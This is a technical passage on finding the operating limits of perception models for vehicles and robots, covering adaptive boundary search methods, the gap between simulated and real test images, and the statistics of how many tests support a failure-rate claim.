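One study examined how accurate a perception system must be to keep the whole system safe. In one example, a controller balances a pendulum using imperfect estimates of its angle and speed. Testing a 21 × 21 grid of error levels with 10,000 simulations each took 4.41 million runs. The Gaussian process identified most of the safe set after 5,000 runs.

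Noise made points near the border hard to classify. With 100 runs per point, the Gaussian process left out many safe points because their estimates were too uncertain. With 5,000 runs per point, it could classify them but lost much of its efficiency. Katz and colleagues therefore developed a method that runs one simulation at a time, counts passes and failures at each point, and shares part of each count with neighbouring points. On the pendulum, it found most of the safe set after only 500 runs.

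If results are shared between points too far apart, passes on the safe side of the boundary make nearby unsafe points look safe. The method therefore learns a separate sharing distance, or length scale, for each point, which is shorter where the failure probability changes quickly. A tester who guesses a single length scale for all points could end up confident in the wrong boundary.

### Samplers that miss part of the border

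Some adaptive methods trace a boundary less well than random tests do. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, studied simulators whose output jumps as the inputs change. They trained a support vector machine classifier to separate the two sides of the boundary, and compared ways of choosing new tests.

Margin sampling, a common way to choose the next test, picks the candidates closest to the current estimate of the border. Cluster sampling groups the candidates near the border and picks the centre of each group. On two wavy borders in two dimensions, both did worse than random sampling by the Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest gap between the true border and the estimated one. Both methods repeatedly tested the same stretches of the border and missed others entirely. On the waviest border, random sampling was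 the best method in the early stages.

The F1 score, a common accuracy measure, partly hid the problem. It combines the share of accepted conditions that are acceptable with the share of acceptable conditions that the method accepts. On the pedestrian map, a method that classified every cell correctly except the isolated failure would have an F1 score of 96%, even though it would allow the car to rely on its detector for a slightly hidden pedestrian 10 metres away.

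As a remedy, Betti and colleagues propose generating many candidate tests along the estimated border and running a well-spread subset. This beat the other methods in most of their examples. It improves the estimate of a stretch of border that the initial tests have already found, but it may miss a separate failure region. A tester should therefore start with a broad set of tests, such as a covering array, and reserve part of the budget for random tests throughout.

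Their results also suggest that a Gaussian process is a poor choice when the function jumps, because it smooths over the jump. In a simulation of a genetic switch with four inputs, methods that used one never reached an F1 score of 0.95 within 250 tests, while the proposed classifier sometimes reached 0.99. Jumps may be less of a problem for detectors, since averaging over many images tends to soften them. But detector results can vary under the same conditions, whereas the simulators always gave the same output for the same input. A classifier that treats every missed pedestrian as proof of a failing condition would therefore draw a very ragged boundary.

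### Too many factors

Searching for the border takes many more tests and much more computing time as the number of factors grows. Suppose each test is informative about a patch that spans a fifth of each factor's range. With two factors, the border is a line that crosses about five patches. With eight factors, as in the pedestrian table, a border that crosses the space once passes through about 5⁷, or 78,125, patches. The surrogate also slows down as tests are added. The computing time of a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests, so doubling the tests makes it take eight times as long.

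Ha, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *High Dimensional Level Set Estimation with Bayesian Neural Network*, replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network that also estimates its own uncertainty. In a search for alloys of 16 elements with a desired crystal structure, the network reached an F1 score of 90% within 300 samples, while the other methods reached about 65 to 80%. It also did better at finding where a model that predicts software performance was accurate enough, in tests with 14 and 33 inputs. As a rule of thumb, they prefer the neural network for more than ten inputs and the Gaussian process for fewer. The pedestrian table has eight factors, but adding clothing, sun position and lens dirt would take it above ten.

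Ha and colleagues also argue against the kind of classifier that Betti and colleagues recommend. If nearly all conditions pass, there are too few failures to train the classifier to locate them. A surrogate that predicts the detection rate can still use the difference between 0.99 and 0.93, although both pass. For a fairly good detector, this argument seems the stronger one, unless early tests reveal sharp jumps in the detection rate.

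### AutoODD

The distance between two test conditions is easy to define in metres or lux but harder to define for words such as "snow" or "industrial area". *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) addresses this with a language model. A person first defines a set of categories and the allowed keywords in each. The language model then picks one keyword from each category to describe a test. Software turns the description into an image or a video, runs the model under test on it and returns the result. The method also converts the keywords into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place related meanings close together. It fits a separate Gaussian process to each category. In a chosen share of the steps, the Gaussian processes replace the language model's choice with the test that has the highest predicted chance of failure.

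The first task used images of the ten handwritten digits in ten colours, which gave 100 combinations. The researchers trained one classifier without any 7s, one without any cyan digits, and one without ten random pairs of digit and colour, so each had ten combinations missing from its training data. If a classifier fails on exactly those ten, testing all 100 in random order finds the first failure after about nine tests on average and the last after about 92.

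The agent found failures much faster when they shared a digit or a colour than when they were scattered, partly because it uses separate surrogates for digit and colour. When failures are scattered, each digit and each colour fails in only about one combination in ten, which gives the surrogates almost nothing to learn from. The same problem would arise with a pedestrian detector that copes with fog and with dusk but not with both together.

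The second task tested AirTrack, a real system that detects other aircraft in video. The tests varied time of day, cloud, background, season and weather, giving 1,440 combinations. GPT-4o created the background images, and the researchers added recorded aircraft tracks. Letting the Gaussian processes override the agent's choice of test in a tenth of the steps revealed failures faster than random overrides did, and revealed many more failures than the agent found alone. Giving the agent direct access to the Gaussian processes' uncertainty worked significantly worse than either kind of override, partly because the agent could repeat tests.

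Martin and colleagues present these results mainly as curves of failures found over time, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. They attribute the benefit of the override to exploiting known patterns in one part of the paper and to exploration in another. They also acknowledge that the method can miss isolated failures. The experiments support using a language model to suggest plausible tests and a separate statistical model to track what is already known, but they don't measure how accurately the method locates a boundary.

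### Surrogate-guided search for failures

A surrogate can also guide a search for many failures. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. The simulated robot had to pick up one of seven objects, and the tests varied the object, its position and its orientation.

After each test, the method retrains a surrogate on all the results so far. In one version, the surrogate is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. The method scores each candidate scene by

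α · (predicted chance of failure) + (1 − α) · (distance from earlier tests)

and runs the one with the highest score. The weight α rises from near zero to 0.85, so the search begins with variety and gradually turns towards likely failures. The table gives the share of tests that failed, averaged over ten runs of 200 tests.

| Robot model | Random scenes | Scenes chosen for variety alone | Best guided version |
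|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π₀ | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Variety alone barely improved on random testing, so almost all the gain came from the surrogate. The last column slightly overstates the method's performance because it shows the best of several versions for each robot model. An adaptive search was not worth the effort for OpenVLA, which failed nearly everywhere. The failures found by guided search were somewhat more varied than those found by random testing. With GR00T-N1.6, they covered 83.0% of the possible movement patterns, compared with 78.2% for random testing.

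### From failures to readable rules

A decision tree can condense a list of several hundred failures into rules that help an engineer decide when a car should slow down. The algorithm tries every way of splitting the tests by one factor, such as "distance above 35 metres", and keeps the split that best separates passes from failures. It then splits each group again until the groups are small or contain nearly all passes or nearly all failures. The splits that lead to a group with many failures form a rule, such as "lying, at night, more than 35 metres away".

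Kanwal and colleagues used single decision trees as an alternative surrogate because they are easy to interpret. The trees found many failures but sometimes concentrated too heavily on the largest failure regions. A random forest gave a better balance, but its 150 trees are too many to read as a rule. A tester can use the forest to guide the search, then fit a small tree to the results.

The rule then needs testing on new images, because the algorithm chose it for fitting the old ones. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in all conditions, and the tree compares 40 separate groups of 20 tests. There is an 83% chance that at least one group contains five or more misses. The tree would then identify a condition with an apparent miss rate of 25% or more, even though the true rate there is still 10%.

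To check the example rule, the tester could draw 100 new images from the conditions it describes, without using the search to choose them. They should also draw 100 images for each version of the rule with one part reversed: standing instead of lying, day instead of night, and nearer than 35 metres. If the detector misses 60% of people under the rule and 58% of people lying down at the same distances by day, darkness contributes little and the tester can drop it from the rule. If the miss rate for people standing at night is 12%, posture clearly belongs in the rule. A random sample from outside the rule shows how many failures the rule leaves unexplained. The same checks apply to a summary written by a language model, such as the one *AutoODD* produces at the end of an audit.

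### Failure rates from a biased search

The abstract of *FATE-VLA* reports that the success rate of GR00T-N1.6, a robot model, dropped from 64.4% on random scenes to 34.7% on scenes chosen by the search. The model was unchanged, and the rate dropped because the search chose harder scenes. Neither figure shows how often the model would fail in use, because even the random scenes depended on the tester's choice of objects and positions. The second figure also depends on the search method.

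Testers can sometimes correct for this by weighting each result. Let u(x) be the probability of condition x in use and g(x) the probability that the search selects it. If fᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimated failure rate after n tests is

(1/n) · Σᵢ fᵢ · u(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

Suppose 10% of encounters involve a difficult condition in which the detector misses half of all pedestrians, and it misses 2% in the rest. The true miss rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 6.8%. If a search spends 80% of its tests on the difficult condition, the expected miss rate across those tests is 40.4%. Giving each difficult test a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and each of the others a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 brings the expected result back to 6.8%.

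The correction works only if the tester knows g(x) and g(x) is above zero wherever failures can occur in use. Straddle and most falsifiers break this requirement because they always run the test with the best score, so no other test can be selected at that step. The corrected estimate can also be very noisy. In the example, 100 tests would include only 20 outside the difficult condition, and a single miss among them would raise the estimated failure rate by 4.5 percentage points. It is usually simpler to estimate the failure rate from a separate random sample and use the adaptive tests only to find failures and trace the boundary.

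## Whether rendered, generated and staged tests predict real performance

An adaptive search needs images of whatever conditions it picks, such as someone crouching in fog at dusk. Testers rarely have photographs of such scenes, so they usually have to create the images or stage the scene, and then check whether the results hold on real roads.

### Six sources of test images

| Source | Factors the tester can set | Basis of the ground truth | What can go wrong |
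|---|---|---|---|
| Found photographs | None, only select | Human annotators | Rare combinations are missing, and conditions tend to occur together |
| Edited photographs | Weather, blur, noise, pasted obstacles | Labels of the original photograph | The effect ignores distance or lighting, or hides the object |
| Rendered scenes | Almost all, including pose and occlusion | Exact values from the simulator | Simplified weather, materials and camera; few 3D models |
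| Images from generative models | Whatever a text prompt can describe | The prompt | The image doesn't match the prompt |
| Reconstructed drives | Camera position and sometimes objects | Labels of the recorded drive | Distortions away from the recorded route |
| Track or fog chamber | Distance, speed, obstacles, a dummy's pose, fog | Measured positions | Dummies differ from people, sites are small and runs are few |

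Found photographs are the most realistic, but they may not match the camera under test. *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, notes that detectors also lose accuracy when moved from one real dataset to another recorded with different vehicles and sensors.

Rendering gives the most control, but how realistic it has to be depends on the test. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said a simulator good enough to test how a vehicle plans its route may be unsuitable for testing perception. Lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are expensive to reproduce.

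Physical tests use the real camera and real light, so any mismatch with real conditions lies mainly in what the camera is looking at. They are also slow, and developers often use the few runs they have time for to adjust the simulator, which makes those runs weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, used their real-car runs both to calibrate their simulated stop-sign tests and to confirm them.

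Some testers use mixed reality, in which a real vehicle drives among virtual objects. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared camera images from pure simulation and mixed reality with real ones, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Pure simulation scored 0.21 and mixed reality 0.93. But a mixed-reality image that is mostly real can score highly even if the virtual pedestrian in it looks nothing like a person.

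### Three kinds of agreement

A simulator can miss failures that occur in reality, which creates false confidence, or produce failures that don't, which creates false alarms (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Only 61 used more than one type of measure, such as both image quality and driving behaviour, and even these don't establish which differences change a test's result.

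Simulated and real tests can agree on the average score, the ranking of conditions, or which individual cases fail. The invented figures below show why matching averages are not enough to locate a boundary.

| Condition | Real detection probability | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, 20 m | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Clear air, 40 m | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Fog, 20 m | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
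| Fog, 40 m | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Suppose the requirement is 0.90 and the detector actually fails it only in fog at 40 metres. Simulator A predicts the average exactly, but it predicts that the detector will pass only in clear air at 40 metres, and it ranks fog at 40 metres as the second-easiest condition.

Simulator B is too pessimistic, but it ranks the conditions correctly. If a simulator's detection probability always rises and falls with the real one, so that p_sim(x) = g(p(x)) for some increasing function g, the acceptable set is

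A = {x : p_sim(x) ≥ g(r)}

The tester then needs real tests only to find g(r), the simulated score that corresponds to the requirement. For simulator B, any threshold above 0.45 and up to 0.82 classifies all four conditions correctly. This method fails if the simulator exaggerates one factor more than another, for instance darkness more than rain, because no single threshold then fits both.

Agreement in matched cases is the most demanding kind. The tester creates the same scene in real and synthetic form and compares the results one by one. *Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) pairs each object in a real picture with its synthetic copy and compares how well a perception algorithm handles the two. The paper demonstrates the method on rocks in images of lunar terrain.

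A detector can have the same detection rate in simulation as in real images but miss different pedestrians, which comparing matched cases can reveal. Suppose it misses 10 of 100 pedestrians in real images and 10 of the same 100 in simulation. If the misses are unrelated, it will miss only one pedestrian in both, on average. The simulator then gives the right detection rate for this cell, but probably for the wrong reasons, so there is little basis for trusting it in cells without real tests.

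### TNO's comparison of real and simulated roads

In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO ran a small and a large version of YOLOv8 on real and simulated images of cars, trucks and buses. Their first experiment used five scenes from the KITTI road dataset and Virtual KITTI 2, which copies those scenes frame by frame in a game engine.

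For the second, they took video from a fixed camera at a junction in Eindhoven and annotated 60 frames for each of four conditions. They rebuilt the junction from aerial images and 3D building data, then rendered 1,000 frames per condition with vehicles placed at random. The table gives the larger detector's average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.25.

| Scene | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
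| KITTI, crowded urban area | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| KITTI, urban road and busy junction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| KITTI, mostly stationary camera at a junction | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| KITTI, forest road | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| KITTI, motorway | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Eindhoven, daylight | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Eindhoven, daylight and rain | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Eindhoven, night | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Eindhoven, night and rain | 0.61 | 0.59 |

On KITTI, the averages over the five scenes are close, at 0.68 and 0.65. The same scenes are easiest and hardest in reality and in simulation, but the order of the other three differs. The scene with the stationary camera is fourth in reality but second in simulation.

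At the junction, the worst condition in simulation was not the worst in reality. Real darkness lowered the score by 0.03, and rain at night lowered it by another 0.15. Simulated darkness lowered it by 0.17, and adding rain didn't lower it further. If the requirement were 0.70, the detector would pass on dry nights in reality but fail in simulation. Lowering the threshold for simulated scores wouldn't fix this, because any threshold that passes the dry night (0.56) also passes the rainy one (0.59). The smaller detector showed the same reversal between dry and rainy nights.

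Some of the differences come from the ground-truth labels. In the crowded KITTI scene, human annotators marked 2,898 vehicles, while the simulator listed 5,327, including some so hidden that people could hardly see them. The larger detector therefore had 345 misses in the real images and 1,681 in the simulated ones. It also had far more false positives in the real images, partly because it found cars that the annotators had left out. Testers should apply the same rule for which objects count to both sets before attributing the differences to the renderer.

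The real evidence from the junction is also limited, because sixty frames from one rainy night can't show how much rainy nights differ. But Fokkinga and colleagues cite a much larger comparison with the same kind of mismatch. Detectors did best in clear weather on the simulated SHIFT dataset, but under overcast skies on real images from BDD100K.

### Artificial weather and real weather

Edited photographs avoid some of these problems because the street and its vehicles are real and only the weather is artificial. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. They trained the models on Cityscapes, then compared the models' scores under 15 artificial corruptions with their scores on ACDC's real images of fog, rain, snow and night.

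Across models, the average score under artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the score in real bad conditions. For individual conditions, the correlation was 0.867 between artificial and real snow, 0.349 between artificial and real fog, and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680.

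Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. That is reasonable for the overall average, but it doesn't help much in finding an operating limit. If every model lost 10 points in artificial fog and 40 in real fog, the artificial and real scores would correlate perfectly, but a fog limit based on the artificial tests would still be badly wrong. The weak result for fog is a particular problem because fog is one of the factors for which testers most need a limit in metres.

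Checking that artificial weather looks realistic is an even weaker test. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusted its artificial rain and snow until certain appearance statistics fell within the range of real photographs. It notes that this doesn't show whether models would rank the same in real weather.

### PromptAttack

Text-to-image models can produce scenes that nobody has photographed or modelled in 3D. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) combines such a model with combinatorial testing in a method called PromptAttack. The method takes combinations of attributes from a covering array for triples, turns each into a text prompt, and generates 16 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion. It then ranks the combinations by the classifier's median score for the correct class, so a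 few bad images can't determine the ranking.

In one experiment, the prompts for minivan images varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and surroundings. PromptAttack tested 1,230 of the 18,720 combinations. One of the worst combinations was a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. The classifier ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 such images as snowplows, although changing any one of these attributes alone had not misled it. Snowplows are often orange and often in snow, and a rear view doesn't show that the plough is missing.

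The researchers then found 16 real photographs that matched the prompt. The classifiers each labelled between six and eight of them as snowplows, so the failure also occurs in real images. But the generated images poorly predicted how often it occurs. VGG16 made this mistake on 25% of generated images and 50% of the photographs. ConvNeXt-B made it on 1% of generated images and 38% of the photographs, so a tester who relied on generated images would have wrongly cleared it. Sixteen photographs is a small sample, but a true rate of 1% would almost never produce six failures in it. However, the photographs may have differed from the generated images in ways that the prompt didn't specify.

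### SCROD

Prompts are a poor way to set an angle or a distance. When Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, asked Stable Diffusion for a car rotated by 50 degrees, the orientation was generally wrong and varied from image to image. Their pipeline therefore uses a separate step for each factor:

1. A segmentation model cuts a car out of a photograph.
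2. An image generator recolours it, guided by the car's outlines.
3. Another model rotates it to a chosen angle, and a third sharpens the result.
4. Ordinary image processing sets its size and position.
5. The tester adds a plain background or has a model paint a scene around the car.

These steps take about 50 seconds per image on one high-end graphics processor. At that speed, the 4,800 images for the pairwise pedestrian tests described earlier would take nearly three days.

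The pipeline found failures that depended on small changes. The detector FCOS labelled a purple coupé a "suitcase" in all 16 images that showed it turned by −80 degrees in front of a painted street, but recognised a car in all 16 at −70 degrees. On a plain grey background, a version of Faster R-CNN failed on every image of a small sports car at −50 degrees, whatever the car's colour, while RetinaNet failed on 4% and the largest YOLOv5 model on none.

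Boreiko and colleagues argue that because a failure occurs mainly in one detector, faulty images are not the cause. This is a good reply to the objection that the image might not show a car at all, but it is less convincing against subtler faults, because an unnatural texture could mislead only one detector. Photographs of a similar car at both angles would show whether the failure also occurs with real images. SCROD also places only one object in each scene, so it can't yet test occlusion.

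### When an image no longer matches its label

A generative model can alter a test image so that it no longer matches its label, and a correct detection may then be scored as an error. Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, tried using generative models to make rendered car interiors more photorealistic. In preliminary trials, the models sometimes moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera from the front to the side, so the researchers left these models out of their method.

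The simplest safeguard is to have people check every image, but that is slow. Metzen and colleagues used another model, CLIP, to check 40,000 generated car images. About 89% matched the colour, background and type of car in the prompt. This figure is an estimate because CLIP also makes mistakes.

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a validator that compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures, such as differences in texture and structure. A classifier trained on human-checked examples then decides whether the alteration is valid. If the classifier isn't confident enough, a person labels some of the uncertain images and it trains again. On a public dataset and a set of power-grid photographs with artificial fog, rain and snow, the validator averaged 97% accuracy, at least 12.9 percentage points better than two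 earlier methods with the same amount of human work.

A check for valid images that is 97% accurate may still be too inaccurate when a detector's performance is close to a strict requirement. Suppose the detector finds 99% of pedestrians in valid images, but 3% of the images that pass the check no longer show a recognisable person. If it detects no one in those images, its measured rate would be 0.97 × 0.99, or about 96%, and it would fail a 98% requirement that it meets on valid images.

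Filtering can also cause the opposite error and make the detector look better than it is. Ghobari and colleagues count a snow scene as invalid if the white-out is so dense that experts couldn't find the fault in the equipment. That makes sense for their customer, but a car can encounter a real white-out. A tester who discards every image in which people can't see the pedestrian removes the conditions beyond the boundary. For boundary tests, it is safer to reject images only for showing the wrong scene and to record poor visibility as a test level.

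### Rebuilding simulated scenes in a real car

Sorokin and Friedl also checked their rendered tests physically. They tested vision-language models that answer questions about a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. For one BMW prototype, 30.0% of scenes produced at least one wrong answer under random testing, compared with 61.7% under an evolutionary search.

The team then recreated 53 scenes in a real vehicle, using three people, real objects and a doll for the baby. This took up to six hours. Three annotators judged by majority vote that all 53 matched their rendered versions. The team ran the prototype on each image three times and compared its most common answers.

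The prototype's answers about individual features, such as the belt or a suitcase, were either right in both the render and the real car or wrong in both in 89% of cases. This figure doesn't show how many of the render failures recurred in the real car, because the scenes were a random mix of passes and failures, and most of the agreement could come from features that were easy in both versions. If the prototype misread 6% of features in the renders and an unrelated 6% in the real car, the agreement rate would still be 0.94² + 0.06², or 89%, but only 6% of the render failures would have recurred.

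To measure what share of simulated failures also occur in the real world, a tester should rebuild only scenes that failed in simulation and count how many fail again. Rebuilding a separate sample of scenes that passed would show how often the model fails in the real world after passing in simulation.

The two versions disagreed in only 2% of cases on the driver's emotion and gender and on phones. Most disagreements involved seat belts over black shirts or luggage partly hidden behind the front seats. A tester could therefore rely on the renders more for some questions than for others, at least in this car. Some disagreement may be random, since the system's answers to repeated identical images were only a little over 90% consistent.

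### Reconstructed drives

Neural reconstruction turns a recorded drive into a 3D scene that software can render from new camera positions. One technique, the neural radiance field (NeRF), stores the scene in a network that predicts colour and density at each point. Another, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs, which are easier to edit than a network.

Lindström, Hess and Lilja (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, tested object detectors on real drives and on neural radiance field (NeRF) reconstructions of them. Further training to tolerate the distortions in reconstructed images made the detectors more robust to simulated data and, in some cases, improved their results on real images. Two standard measures of image similarity were strong indicators of the gap between the detectors' results on real and simulated images.

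After the extra training, boundary test results apply only to the retrained detector, so the developer has to either put that version in the car or test the original some other way.

*Real2Sim* (2026) combines Gaussian splatting with simulated physics, so users can change a recorded scene and let objects in it interact. A tester could add a pedestrian to a street where none was recorded. But the tester could not then compare the edited scene with a matching real one, and that comparison was the reason to trust the reconstruction.

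### Driving world models

World models generate whole driving videos from inputs such as a road layout and the positions of other vehicles. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) took a 3D detector trained on real data and ran it on videos from six world models. The detector scored between 22.0% and 33.2%, compared with a reference score of 44.7%. A tester who trusted the videos would blame the detector for many errors that come from the world model.

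Visual quality was a poor predictor of detector performance. OpenDWM produced the most convincing individual objects and received the highest human ratings for realism, yet the detector scored lowest on its videos. The detector scored highest on videos from DiST-4D, which also generates depth. Newer world models may be much better, but a tester can check any of them the same way, using a detector whose performance on real images is already known.

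Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared real and generated versions of the same traffic scenes in *Drive&Gen*, a study supported by the driverless taxi operator Waymo. They fed both versions to a model that plans the car's path and sampled ten paths from each. In 69.6% of 5,000 scenes, the two sets of paths showed no statistically significant difference.

That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because about 95% of scenes should pass at the 5% significance level if the planner responds to both versions in the same way. The test also misses large errors. When the researchers stopped giving the generator the positions of the other vehicles, 55.3% of scenes still passed. The results also don't apply to a pedestrian detector, because the generated videos were only 128 pixels wide. At that resolution, an adult 40 metres from the example camera would appear less than 5 pixels tall.

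### The same answer from different evidence

Even in matched scenes, a model can give the same answer for different reasons. It might steer correctly in a real scene because of the lane markings and in the simulated copy because of an artefact in the sky. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in three driving models, using images from ten generators. They found the smallest change to each image that would shift the model's output, then compared where those changes fell in the real and synthetic versions. Output agreement and visual similarity were at best weakly related to whether the model had used the same parts of the scene.

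This method needs gradients from inside the model, so it can't be used in black-box testing. A tester can investigate the same question by making the same change to real images and their matching renders, such as covering the pedestrian's legs in 100 of each. If detection falls from 95% to 70% in the real images but only to 93% in the renders, the detector relies on the legs much less in simulation. The simulator's occlusion results are then not safe to use, even though the detection rates matched before the change.

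## How many tests support a claim about failure rates

Even if test images match reality perfectly, a tester has to decide how many to run in each cell. One is far too few, because a detector that misses half the pedestrians in a cell will still pass a single test half the time. At the usual confidence level of 95%, one pass rules out only failure rates above 95%.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the failure rate in a cell, which is one minus the detection probability. If the images are independent draws from the cell, the chance that the detector passes all n of them is

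(1 − p)ⁿ

To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough passes that a detector with this failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of achieving them:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small failure rates, n is about 3/p. The table also gives the number of images needed if the detector misses one of them.

| Failure rate to rule out | Images needed with no misses | Images needed with one miss |
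|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The 95% describes the method rather than any one detector. If testers ran 299 images on each of many detectors with a failure rate of exactly 1%, about one in 20 would pass by having no misses. Good detectors will often fail too. One with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing.

Engineers have long used tests of this kind on mechanical and electrical parts, according to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024). The paper cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to show 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The bound above requires 22, so the lower figure must depend on an additional assumption.

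This method is impractical for very strict targets. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies the same bound to driving and assumes that people cause at most one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. If the limit for perception failures is a twentieth of that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 15 billion kilometres without a fatality to show this.

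### From one cell to 119,808

Putting one image in every valid cell of the pedestrian table takes 119,808 images. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% in every cell takes 299 images per cell, or about 35.8 million in total, if the detector never misses. The SCROD pipeline needs 50 seconds per image, so one graphics processor would take 57 years to make them all.

Testing every cell once therefore doesn't prove that the detector is reliable in every cell. If it passed one test in each cell, the tester could say with 95% confidence that its failure rate, averaged equally over all cells, was below 0.0025%. But it could still miss half the pedestrians in four of the cells, because a detector with that flaw would pass all four of those tests about 6% of the time.

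When a tester judges thousands of cells at once, some that should fail will pass by chance. Suppose that 1,000 of the cells have a failure rate of 1%, and the tester runs 299 images in each. About 50 of these cells will pass. To have 95% confidence in all the verdicts together, the tester can divide the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of cells (the Bonferroni correction). Each cell then needs 1,462 passes instead of 299, and the total rises to about 175 million images. This supports a much stronger claim with only about five times as many images, but the original total was already impractical.

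Errors in the other direction are even more common. If the true failure rate were 0.5% everywhere, about 93,000 cells would have at least one miss in 299 images. A tester who reran only those cells until they passed would no longer have 95% confidence in any of them.

### Images that are not independent

Counting video frames as separate tests can understate a detector's failure rate. Suppose a detector never finds 5% of pedestrians, perhaps because of their clothing, and always finds the rest. A ten-second clip of one pedestrian, recorded at 30 frames per second, has a 95% chance of producing 300 passes. A tester who counts each frame as a test would then conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, although it is 5%.

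A standard formula converts m related images into an equivalent number of independent ones for estimating an average:

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the results of two images from the same clip. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 frames are worth about two independent images. If it is 0.1, they are worth about ten.

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether lidar detectors that discard uncertain detections of cars still kept wrong detections within a set limit after a change of distance, weather or dataset. The number of clear answers depended heavily on what they counted as an independent test. Of 240 comparisons, 168 gave a clear answer when they treated every frame as independent, but only five did when they treated each continuous recording as one unit.

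The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames but only 150 recordings, each about 20 seconds long. Showing that an error rate is below 1% takes at least 299 independent recordings. Only 24 of the recordings show rain in daylight, so even if none of them contained an error, we could only conclude that the error rate in those conditions is below about 12%. Recordings made on the same day with the same car also may not be fully independent.

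Failures also cluster for reasons other than near-identical frames. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, point out that a vehicle can enter conditions that make a series of mistakes likely, and that one error can corrupt the software's internal state and cause more. They developed methods for assessors who doubt that test runs are independent. In some of their scenarios, a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with some, presumably because a long run of successes could mean that the tests were repeating one another.

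Rendered images have the same weakness. If a simulator has only 20 different human bodies, 299 renders contain at most 20 independent draws of a person. If body shape decides whether the detector succeeds, a tester who sees no failures can only conclude that the failure rate is below 14%, however many images they render. The bound for 299 tests applies only if each image has a newly drawn person, outfit and background.

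### Sharing evidence between cells

Most cells will never have 299 independent images. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) ran a YOLOv12 detector on the validation images of BDD100K and split the results by weather and time of day. The detector found 65.3% of people overall, 65.0% on clear days and 58.1% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found five of 22 people. The overall figure does not show this drop, but 22 people are too few to measure it well, since the true rate there could be from about 8% to 45%.

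Their method keeps the evidence for each condition separate, so a rare condition keeps a wide margin of uncertainty. A hierarchical model instead assumes that the rates in different cells come from a common distribution, and pulls each estimate towards those of similar cells. The pull is strongest where images are few. Suppose similar conditions have an average detection rate of 60%, and the model gives this average the weight of 20 images. The estimate for fog at dawn or dusk becomes

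(5 + 20 × 0.60) / (22 + 20) ≈ 40%

If fog at dawn is much like the other conditions, 40% is a better estimate than 23%. But if it is unusually hard for the detector, the model's estimate understates the problem.

Regression uses results from each combination of conditions to estimate detection rates for other combinations that share some of the same factor levels. In its simplest form, each level of each factor adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of detection. Thirty numbers then describe all 119,808 cells of the pedestrian table, and a few thousand images might be enough to estimate them. For example, if a detector finds 98% of pedestrians in the easiest conditions, 92% when only the distance increases to 40 metres and 95% when only the light changes to dusk, the regression predicts 82% at 40 metres at dusk. Predicting the rate without testing that combination reduces the number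 of images needed, but an error in the prediction could go unnoticed.

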